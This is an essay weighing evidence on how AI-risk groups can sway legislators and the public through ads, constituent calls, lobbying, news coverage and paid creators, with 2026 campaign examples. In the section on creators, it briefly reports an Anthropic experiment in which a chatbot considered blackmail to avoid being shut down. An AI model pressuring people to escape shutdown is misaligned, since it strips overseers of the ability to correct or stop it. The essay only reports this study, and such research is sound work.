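The usual evidence that ads move legislators by moving the public is a campaign from 1993 and 1994. The health insurance industry ran ads in which a couple called Harry and Louise worried about President Bill Clinton's plan to reform health care. The characters became household names, the plan failed in Congress, and several analysts attributed its failure to the ads' effect on the public.

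Reynolds and Hall (2018), in *Issue Advertising and Legislative Voting on the Affordable Care Act*, think this may well be an exaggeration, and cite other researchers who doubted it. A bill that would have changed the whole health system could have failed for many reasons, and there was no comparison group. The characters' fame doesn't show that the ads worked, since people can remember an ad that never changed their minds. Wolton quotes Bill McInturff, who helped with the campaign, making the fairly modest claim that the ads had helped to stop such a large bill from passing before the public had heard its consequences discussed.

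The belief that the Harry and Louise ads defeated Clinton's health plan may have mattered more than the ads themselves. Whether or not the belief is correct, it gives legislators who hold it a reason to fear the next expensive campaign. Interest groups evidently thought the characters still had some value, because in 2009 they hired the same actors to play them again, this time in favour of health reform.

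### $200 million on health reform

The fight over President Barack Obama's health reform, the Affordable Care Act, set a record for issue advertising. Interest groups spent over $200 million on television ads about it in 2009. By comparison, political action committees and similar groups in the health sector had spent less than $50 million over the previous two-year election cycle.

*Targeted Issue Advertising and Legislative Strategy* (Hall and Reynolds, 2012) examined which legislators interest groups target with ads, using an earlier fight over Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. It did not cover the ads' effect on votes. Reynolds and Hall later tested that effect for the Affordable Care Act, in House committees and on the House floor.

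The researchers used records of the ads on each television station to calculate how much advertising reached each congressional district. Because television markets cross district lines, they weighted each market's ad count by the share of the district's residents who live there. For example, if 60% of a district's residents live in a market where stations ran 50 ads, and 40% live in a market where stations ran 100, the district's figure is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70 ads.

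The main difficulty is that groups choose where to advertise. If they favour districts whose representatives already lean their way, ads will coincide with favourable votes even if the ads do nothing. Reynolds and Hall expected this bias to make the ads look more effective than they were. But they found no convincing effect even when they left the bias uncorrected, relaxed the usual statistical standards, or looked only at the representatives most likely to change their votes.

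Several things could explain this. Both sides advertised heavily, so their ads may have cancelled out. Health reform was the biggest political issue of the year, and representatives had plenty of other information about what their voters and party leaders wanted. The ads, or the fear of them, may also have changed the bill before anyone voted on it. Wolton raises this objection to studies of campaign donations, arguing that a bill that reaches a vote already reflects what its drafters expected interest groups to do.

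A very small effect could also have gone undetected. The House passed its version of the bill in November 2009 by 220 votes to 215, so it would have failed if three of its supporters had switched sides. No comparison of 435 members could rule out an effect of that size. Still, the groups together spent over $200 million and presumably hoped for a larger effect.

### Calls and emails from constituents

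Experiments on messages from constituents have found much larger effects. A coalition in New Hampshire let Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher, study its campaign for smoke-free workplaces as a field experiment. Emails from constituents raised legislators' support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points, according to Bergan's *How to get responses from your legislator* (2023). The original paper, whose conclusion appears in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), suggested that phone calls might have an even larger effect, because legislators say they pay more attention to them.

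Bergan and Rick Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan, where a coalition was campaigning in 2011 for a law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned state legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill, and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. If they agreed, the firm immediately connected them to the legislator's office.

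Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Twenty-two calls worked about as well as 65, perhaps because state legislators rarely hear from constituents about most bills. Party, gender and the competitiveness of the district made no detectable difference.

These numbers are encouraging for a campaign aimed at a state legislature. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) describes the Future of Life Institute's ads in North Carolina as an attempt to convince state lawmakers that they were running out of time. The state has 170 legislators, so giving each of them 22 calls would take 3,740 callers, or about one adult in 2,300. The ads didn't ask viewers to call, but the institute could use its action alerts to ask for calls once there is a bill.

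Ads produce calls less reliably than the Michigan method. The consulting firm handled every step of the call except talking to the legislator, while someone who sees a television ad has to remember the request, find a number and dial it. Bergan also warns that the effect is probably smaller on prominent, partisan issues. Few people had followed the anti-bullying bill in the news, and the parties had no clear positions on it. A state bill on testing AI systems may be similar, but a fight in Congress over whether to override state AI laws is not.

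Emails to legislators may have become less effective since the New Hampshire experiment. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which the number of messages made no difference to their response on prominent issues and had a negative effect on less prominent ones. The paper's explanation is that sending another email now takes almost no money or effort, so a large number of emails no longer shows that people care, and legislators go by whether they trust the source. Survey answers are weaker evidence than recorded votes, but these findings are a reason to prefer 20 calls to 2,000 identical emails.

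Legislators also discount messages they disagree with. Bergan and colleagues asked local officials to judge an email about the minimum wage from an imaginary constituent. Officials who disagreed with the email thought the writer understood the issue less, was less sincere and was less typical of the community. Summarising and citing a study raised their rating of the writer's understanding, and did so more than claiming to have read a lot. An AI-risk group could apply this on the page its ads link to, by giving visitors a relevant finding and asking them to write the rest of the letter.

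### Telling legislators what voters think

A group may be able to influence legislators by showing them what their constituents think, without getting constituents to write. In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special session of the legislature to consider new spending. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators would like to follow public opinion more closely than they do, but often don't know what it is.

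The experiment had a small sample because a state legislature has few members. It changed individual votes but not the outcome of the tax rebate bill it used, which passed the House by 51 to 16, according to Vote Smart, a site that records legislators' votes. An early reanalysis suggested that the information had also influenced colleagues who never received it, but Coppock (2017), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew this conclusion after other researchers found a coding error. The experiment was too small to show whether the information had spread.

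The same approach could be useful on AI. Few of the senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' April survey expected AI to be a top issue for midterm voters. Bergan also says policymakers tend to believe the public agrees with them more than polls show. A district poll could correct a legislator on both points without any airtime.

However, honest polls help a group only if its policy is popular. If a district's views match the national figures, its representative would learn that a large majority wants independent safety standards, but probably also that most people don't want companies to stop developing powerful AI. MIRI might prefer that legislators remain unsure about public support for stopping.

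None of these experiments tested whether ads change what legislators believe about voters. An ad is poor evidence of public opinion because it shows only that someone paid for it. A sponsor might do better to publish a district poll and use the ad to draw the legislator's attention to it.

### Talking to politicians instead

Some AI safety advocates would rather spend the money reaching politicians in person. The former director of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, has called for much more "political advertising", meaning personal contact with politicians to explain the risk from superintelligence and what they can do about it.

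The argument is that a policy idea's impact is roughly its quality multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind it, so an excellent proposal with no advocates achieves nothing. AI developers may adopt a better safety technique without much persuasion because they want systems that follow instructions, but they have much less reason to welcome a law that restricts them.

Staff time is also scarce. Suppose a congressional staffer works 3,000 hours a year and splits them evenly among six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If AI is one of 20 technology topics, it gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour a year. An advocate therefore has to earn the staffer's attention, perhaps with a two-page handout, a vivid anecdote or an invitation to a happy hour.

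The diagnosis is convincing, but experiments give only limited support to the remedy. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists on four field experiments in two state legislatures. In a southern state, a veterans' advocate who was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern briefed randomly chosen legislators face to face about veterans' bills. The advocate met 22 of the 24 assigned legislators, but the briefings made them no more likely to cosponsor the bills. When a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to other legislators, their support rose by about 4 points.

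The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where a college lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent legislators research on funding for higher education and asked them to support it on Twitter. The research had no detectable effect. In the last experiment, nobody in either group posted anything.

Cosponsorship and tweets are public gestures, so Camp and colleagues could have missed a legislator who was privately convinced. But the staffer's success suggests that the information was useful and that legislators were wary of it when it came from a lobbyist. Two earlier experiments they describe support this interpretation. In one, a call from an interest group's employee had no effect, while calls from constituents may have helped. In the other, lobbyists influenced legislative staff by taking them to dinner but not by meeting them in the capitol building.

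Legislators know far more about veterans than about superintelligence, so a first briefing on AI could teach them more than one on veterans. ControlAI's briefings could be evidence of this, but it is hard to say how many lawmakers the briefings won over without a comparison group of similar lawmakers who got none.

### Ads aimed at lawmakers on AI

Few AI-risk ads have been aimed as narrowly as a full-page ad from the Future of Life Institute (2024). It asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, by name to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but we can't tell from one decision whether the ad made him any more likely to sign.

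The Alliance for Secure AI started running ads in Washington on June 30, 2025, while the Senate was debating a budget bill that included a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. Early the next morning, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The timing is weak evidence that the ads influenced the vote, because the ads had been running for less than a day and opponents of the moratorium had been campaigning for weeks. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* describes one of their petitions.

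Some groups now use election ads to send legislators a signal. Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic political committee that favours AI regulation, entered Senate races in October 2026 with $2.5 million of ads against the Republicans Jon Husted in Ohio and Roger Marshall in Kansas. Other senators may take notice, but they will feel threatened only if they think such ads lose candidates votes. The Republicans who feared the Tea Party during the climate debate had already seen colleagues lose primaries. Opponents of regulation are also advertising to lawmakers. Stoll, in *See The Woke AI Father's Day Scenario*, describes an ad by the Innovation Council, a technology group, that opposes state AI rules by showing a chatbot in New York objecting to the term "Father's Day".

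The campaign aimed at Representative Lori Trahan comes closest to showing that ads affected a bill. MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan* reports that the petition against overriding state AI laws, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its partners, had over 3,800 signatures when it launched in May 2026. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte still released a draft on June 4 that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

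On July 23 Trahan cosponsored another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors presented as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). By December Trahan had a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The revised version is much closer to what ARI had told constituents to ask for in its ads.

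The ads may have helped, but Trahan was also under pressure from others. State lawmakers in Massachusetts had objected before the petition began, and MacKenzie mentions a letter from more than forty civil society groups in the week before the ads. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A representative who needs Democratic votes for a bill could have made the same change without receiving any calls. ARI could at least have counted the calls its ads produced by printing a phone number in them that it used nowhere else.

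A proper test would be easier in the states. A sponsor could randomly choose half the districts in a legislature, show residents there online ads asking them to call about a bill, and compare the votes of the two groups of legislators. In a legislature the size of North Carolina's, with 85 members in each group, the margin of error would be about 15 points, too wide to reliably detect an effect like the one in Michigan. Running the test in four such states would cut the margin to about 7.5 points.

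## Do news coverage and online creators spread concern better than bought ads?

A group that wants more people to worry about AI can buy ads, seek news coverage, or pay independent creators to make videos. Ads give the group the most control, and it can repeat an ad until viewers remember it, whereas journalists drop a subject when it stops being new. When a group sponsors a video, it picks the creator and usually the topic, but the creator explains the topic to followers who already trust the channel.

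| | Bought ads | News coverage | Sponsored creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the message | Full | Very little | Partial |
| Credibility | Low, since the sponsor is praising its own cause | Depends on the outlet and the person quoted | Borrowed from the creator |
| Reach | Whatever the budget buys | Anything from nobody to most of the country | Roughly the creator's usual audience |
| Repetition | Easy | Ends with the story | Often a single video |
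| Predictability | High | Low | Moderate |

### What news stories do to public discussion

The effect of news is hard to measure because outlets cover what their readers already care about. To get around this, King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 outlets, most of them small, and randomized when some of their stories ran. In each of 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, two to five outlets wrote about a subject in one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, chose one at random for the articles to appear, and compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

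About three extra articles raised the number of posts on the subject by 19% on the first day. The effect was gone by the sixth day, after 13,166 extra posts, or roughly 4,500 per article. The total equals 63% of a normal day's posts on the subject, or about 10% of a week's. Some of the increase came from new people joining in, not just from the same people posting more. Democrats and Republicans responded by similar amounts.

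This is strong evidence that news gets people talking, but much weaker evidence that it changes their minds. King and colleagues found that the balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the side the articles took. That could happen without anyone being persuaded. Suppose 1,000 people post about a law, 500 on each side, and an article prompts another 50 supporters to post. Support among the posts rises from 50% to 52.4%, although nobody has changed their opinion. King later helped run experiments with a major outlet on what its readers know and think. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outlet's influence was limited.

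AI was not among the 11 policy areas, and the researchers chose quiet weeks, so a huge story could have a different effect. They also looked at a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water, whose timing they had not randomized. It coincided with a one-day rise of more than 300% in posts about water.

### Four bursts of AI coverage

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) describes a British poll published about a week after that statement. When asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 17% of respondents included AI, up from 7% in February 2022. No other cause on the list gained. But ChatGPT came out between the two polls and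 might have caused the whole rise on its own. The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime hardly changed, so people had a new danger in mind without being more afraid overall.

The next burst came in the autumn of 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, appeared in September, and FLI released its statement against superintelligence in October. A book has room for the whole argument, but reviewers decide what most people hear about it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) gave readers of the legal and policy site Lawfare a more doubtful version of the argument. The book and the statement came out only weeks apart, so no poll can separate their effects.

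The largest burst of news coverage began on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and that CBS, the BBC and the Guardian all covered this.

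Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Showing an ad that many times would have cost about $3.4 million at an illustrative $20 per thousand impressions, though a view on X may only mean that someone scrolled past. Coxon was also a more credible messenger than any sponsor. People tend to believe a warning more when it costs the speaker money, and Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

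No group could have planned on an audience that size. Jan Leike was far more senior and had similar complaints when he left OpenAI in 2024, but his announcement got about 6 million views, one twenty-eighth as many.

### What the polls can't attribute

Polls about AI and human extinction are hard to compare because answers depend heavily on wording, and people can fear that something could happen without thinking it likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of voters in late May and early June thought human extinction from AI was likely. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans feared in mid-September that AI could end humanity, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Politico poll also found a majority. The 36-point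 difference between the first two figures doesn't measure how much concern grew. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey from October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, in which 53% already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

It is safer to compare answers to the same question.

| Events between the polls | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the open letters | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction (Britain) | 7%, February 2022 | 17%, mid-2023 |
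| Nothing on the scale of the four bursts | Concerned about AI ending the human race (US) | 37%, March 2025 | 43%, June 2025 |
| The book and the superintelligence statement | Government does too little to regulate AI (US) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
| The Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation | Technology is the country's most important problem (US) | 1%, April 2026 | 1%, autumn 2026 |

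American concern about AI ending the human race rose by 6 points in three months of 2025 without any famous statement or book (YouGov, 2025). Support for more regulation then rose by 5 points over 11 months that included both (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Any effect the book and the statement had on that support was no larger than the ordinary drift in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also shows worry climbing for years before Coxon resigned.

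The last row comes from Gallup's open-ended question, where even the biggest AI story of the year did not get more people to name technology. But AI did rise among people's priorities in Navigator Research's polls, and some of that gain may have come in September. In the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, interest in AI regulation rose along with a different kind of story, the coverage of suicides linked to chatbots.

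September's coverage also carried several messages. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) pointed out that the heads of major AI companies called for a pause in the same week. The digital rights group wanted strict regulation but told Congress not to take the rules from the companies. A reader who grew more worried that week might have been responding to Coxon, to the executives, or to news about AI itself.

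Widespread worry about AI may have put little pressure on politicians because few voters made the issue a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but one-quarter of all voters thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who held both views. Another 4% ranked AI that highly without expecting extinction, presumably because of jobs, children or data centers.

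### Paying for someone else's audience

The videos on the British group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said there was a huge gap in public awareness and that people now get much of their information from creators.

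Research on unfamiliar news outlets supports the idea of paying to reach an audience that someone else has built. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* found that unfamiliar outlets persuade people about as well as established ones do once people see them, but that people avoid them. If the same is true of advocacy groups, ControlAI's own videos may have been persuasive enough but lacked viewers.

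Other groups are trying to get more such videos made. FLI has funded 30 projects since it launched a digital media programme in 2025, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, supports experienced creators who agree to devote 60% of their posts in that time to AI's effects on society. They don't have to talk about extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly covers AI and work for an audience that ads bought in Washington would not reach. About 70% of her audience are women, and it includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora.

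The sponsor gives up some control in return. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, wrote that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone, though he took the view seriously. ControlAI paid to reach Green's audience but didn't convince Green himself. That may have helped, since viewers who know he is unconvinced have less reason to suspect a sales pitch.

Creators also have their own reasons to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species covers AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then got 10 million views. The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) objects to this kind of selection in *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our anxiety about AI", 2026). Anthropic's researchers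 had closed off every acceptable alternative before the model turned to blackmail, and short videos usually leave that out. A viewer who learns this later may trust the next warning less.

A creator's reputation can also fall for reasons unrelated to the sponsor. Rogelberg (2026) reported that Green apologised in August 2026 for using AI after fans accused him of producing videos with it. Groups that spread their money over many creators lose less when this happens.

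None of these groups has published a controlled test of its videos. Even cost per viewer minute, which accounts for how long people watch, would not show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Disputes over who is paying

Critics accuse both sides of astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as spontaneous public feeling. The best-known complaint came from the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder in a video on September 5, 2026. Its English title, *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*, is also the headline of Worrall (2026). According to 虎嗅网, Hossenfelder said a lobbying agency had offered her a large fee for a video about AI destroying humanity but would not name its client. She said the script was already written and specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused, and added that people were also paying for cheerful videos about AI and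 that most such deals stay secret.

Since the client is unknown, no particular AI safety group can be blamed for the offer. ControlAI, by contrast, talks to reporters about its deals, and Green publicly defended the SciShow episode, saying that he wanted viewers to hear a range of views and had also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor.

Huxiu also criticises how FLI's "Protect What's Human" campaign recruited speakers. People First, the public relations firm in charge, advertised for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Recruiting people like this isn't deceptive if they believe what they say and viewers know who organised it, but it is if a teacher reads a firm's script and followers take it for a personal opinion.

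Pro-industry groups have faced the same accusation. Huxiu reports that Build American AI, which opposes strict regulation, paid creators $5,000 a post. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share pro-industry articles, some of them attacking "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor.

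Viewers can learn from a label that someone paid for a video, but not who chose its argument. Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* distinguishes endorsements, which are made for an advertiser and reflect the creator's own opinions or experience, from sponsorships, in which a company finances a video but generally keeps its message out of the content. A video about AI risk paid for by a group that campaigns on AI risk fits neither category very well.

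News coverage can also involve paid publicity work. Coxon denied working with any outside organisation. A forum post by SmokingJoe (2026), *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reports that the news site Pirate Wires then cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with several AI safety clients, had booked Coxon's interviews. If they are right, it is fair to criticise the denial. The warning itself would still not be an ad, because publicists arrange interviews for all sorts of people and Hubinger's reply made news in its own right.

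Some critics claim more broadly that wealthy donors have manufactured the public's fear of AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Polls offer little support for this, since worry about AI was rising well before the creator programmes were large enough to explain it. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed doomers' rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Others suspect that warnings of doom serve companies such as Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, said that advocates were not raising the alarm to help the companies, but he saw a real risk of many advocates being too cozy with them.

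### Using the routes together

An ad can become a news story. When Anthropic ran a commercial in July 2026 about asking hard questions, the technology site Futurism covered it in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026), and readers who never saw the commercial got its most alarming implication from the headline. Strange or blunt ads are more likely to get this kind of coverage. A newspaper has little reason to write about another ad showing farmers and wheat, though it may report what the sponsor spent.

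News can also make risks more believable and create openings for free publicity, neither of which an ad can do for itself. In Engagious's focus groups, an account of the Hugging Face incident made risks plausible that earlier participants had dismissed. A week after Coxon resigned, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) featured an interview with Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of FLI, which had paid $1.2 million to put its message in front of a single state.

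In the experiments by King and colleagues, the extra discussion was over within a week, whereas a group can keep buying ads for as long as it has money. It could hold back part of its budget, then advertise heavily as a big story starts to fade. The group could easily test whether ads work better at that point by running them in randomly chosen cities in the week after the story and elsewhere a month later, and comparing opinion in each set of cities with opinion in cities without ads.

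The early ads may do worse because viewers have just heard the same warning from unpaid coverage and have little left to learn from it. People learned from Coxon's 169 million views that researchers inside the companies are frightened, but not which bill would help.

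## What happens when AI companies advertise too?

News about a researcher quitting an AI company may reduce the additional effect of an AI-risk ad, but it moves viewers in the same direction as the ad, while an opposing ad moves them back. The randomized experiments on AI-risk messages showed each participant only one side, so sponsors can't use them to estimate how much of a message's effect would remain after people saw an opposing one.

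### Hearing both sides

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how competing arguments affect opinion in experiments they published in 2007. Adults and students read arguments about limiting urban growth or about letting an extremist group hold a rally. Some read one side and others read both, and the researchers varied how strong the arguments were and how often participants saw them. Arguments had less effect on people who read both sides, but they still had some. Strength mattered more than repetition, so a group probably can't make a weak argument persuasive by buying more airtime.

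In 2010 they reported that competing arguments of similar strength tended to cancel out when people read them together. When people read them weeks apart, most gave more weight to the one they had read last, because the effect of the first had faded. People who weighed arguments carefully as they read tended to stay with the first one instead.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI-risk ad raises support for a law by 4 percentage points, a company's ad lowers it by 3, and both effects have a half-life of four days. If viewers see both ads on the same day, support rises by 1 point. If the company waits two weeks, only about a third of a point of the first effect remains, and support ends up 2.6 points below where it started. A company that knows when a committee will vote can therefore wait for the other side's ads to run and then advertise just before the vote.

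Even in the first case, the AI-risk ad made a difference of 4 points, because support would have fallen by 3 without it. To measure an ad's effect under competition, a sponsor would need to randomly assign people to see its ad, the opposing ad, both or neither. The useful comparison is between people who saw both ads and those who saw only the opposing ad.

### The value of a lead

Evidence from real elections also suggests that an ad's value depends on what the other side buys. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compares neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different media markets, using the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. One such pair is Fayette and Shelby, two rural Illinois counties with about 22,000 people each. Campaigns buy television ads for a whole market, and its border counties hold only about 5% of its people,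 so the number of ads Fayette's residents see has little to do with Fayette itself.

When the average person saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares widened by about half a point. In a tied race, that would turn 50–50 into 50.25–49.75. The total number of ads had almost no effect on turnout. It is hard to see how a larger total could help either candidate if the two sides split it evenly, although these results don't directly compare volume with imbalance, because one measures turnout and the other measures vote share.

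Spenkuch and Toniatti also found suggestive evidence that each extra ad had about the same effect as the one before. If so, a 22-ad lead has about the same effect whether the totals are 130 to 108 or 30 to 8. But if each viewing adds less than the last, as in the model that Hill and colleagues used, the same lead has less effect when both sides advertise heavily.

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) applied a similar method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, measuring one party's lead in ads over the last 64 days of each campaign. An ad had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, Senate and House as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for offices such as state treasurer. Voters knew less about those candidates and had weaker opinions of them, which supports the idea that ads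 work better on unfamiliar subjects.

The two teams disagree about why a lead in advertising helps. Spenkuch and Toniatti think much of the effect comes from changing which party's supporters turn out. Sides and colleagues found no consistent sign of that and attribute the effect mainly to persuasion. If Spenkuch and Toniatti are right, a lead may do little to raise public support for an AI law, though it could still get people who already agree to call their representative. If the effect is mainly persuasion, a group that wants to change minds has more reason to buy ads and more reason to worry when its opponents do.

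### Ads for data centers

Leading the Future, the political network that opposes strict AI rules, has a nonprofit arm called Build American AI that buys issue ads. Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, reported that Build American AI was launching a campaign in favour of data centers in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. Bloomberg put the cost in the millions of dollars, but the group gave no figure. The group argued that Americans would lose well-paid jobs if investment were driven away. In a survey that August by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of adults opposed new data centers near their homes, the highest share the survey had recorded.

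None of those three states was among the five where the Future of Life Institute launched "Protect What's Human" in February. The two sides' issue ads, at least, have mostly reached different viewers. Their arguments also rarely address the same question, so a viewer in Ohio could decide that a data center would be good for the county and still want outside tests of the models that run in it.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3. A few weeks of industry advertising could still have moved opinion by several points without changing the result of most measures.

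Build American AI's paid creators included left-of-center influencers who ran undisclosed ads on TikTok and Instagram, according to a WIRED investigation cited in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). This press release comes from The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies.

Engagious tested a pro-AI script on its focus groups in 2026, and participants found it weak. If argument strength matters as much as Chong and Druckman found, the script's weakness is good news for AI-risk groups. But an advertising agency with millions of dollars would presumably test many scripts before airing one.

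### A company ad about the dangers of AI

Company image ads promote a company's reputation, and in July 2026 Anthropic ran one that looked much like an AI-risk ad. Landymore describes the opening, in which a house burns and, over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd, a voice asks whether AI can be trusted. Another voice asks who will hit the brakes if we need to, and the picture cuts to hundreds of gravestones. The ad then turns hopeful, with the tagline "There's hope in hard questions." It aired during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland, airtime that few AI safety groups could afford.

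Many people mocked the ad online. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had thought it was satire, and one viral post made fun of a company that answers the question of stopping superintelligence by showing gravestones for half a second.

The commercial could help or hurt the case for regulation. It showed a huge audience that even an AI company takes the danger seriously. But it also suggested that the people asking the hard questions are already working on them inside the company, which might make a law seem less urgent to worried viewers. Unlike Public First Action's issue ads, the commercial aimed to build trust in Anthropic, which viewers could feel without wanting Congress to act.

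### The race in New York

Much more money went into election ads. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal records that Leading the Future and its rival Public First, the network around Public First Action, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th Congressional District. As a state legislator, Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

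Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had spent heavily in 2024. According to The Argument, Fairshake's approach was to run ads against anyone who opposed the industry, or for their opponents. Leading the Future attacked Bores to warn other legislators as well as to keep him out of Congress.

Stan put spending on the attack at over $8.1 million and Public First's support for Bores at about $15 million. Together these are slightly more than Sledge's figure. Bores lost in June. Micah Lasher won the crowded primary, CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) reported, and he had also campaigned on AI safety. Attack ads may well take votes from a candidate in a crowded field, but the people who pay for them can't choose who gets those votes. Even if the ads made Bores lose, the industry did not get an opponent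 of regulation.

Both camps had some reason to be pleased with the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety group, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Bores told Sledge that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue. Both may be right, but Bores also had $15 million of advertising supporting him, his own campaign and a lot of press attention, and nobody can tell from one race how much each contributed to his rise.

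### Why wins and losses say little

Counting wins by the networks' other candidates is no better. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates in primaries, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action's candidates had won every race except Bores's. In November, by contrast, most of the Republicans either network had backed in the closest races lost.

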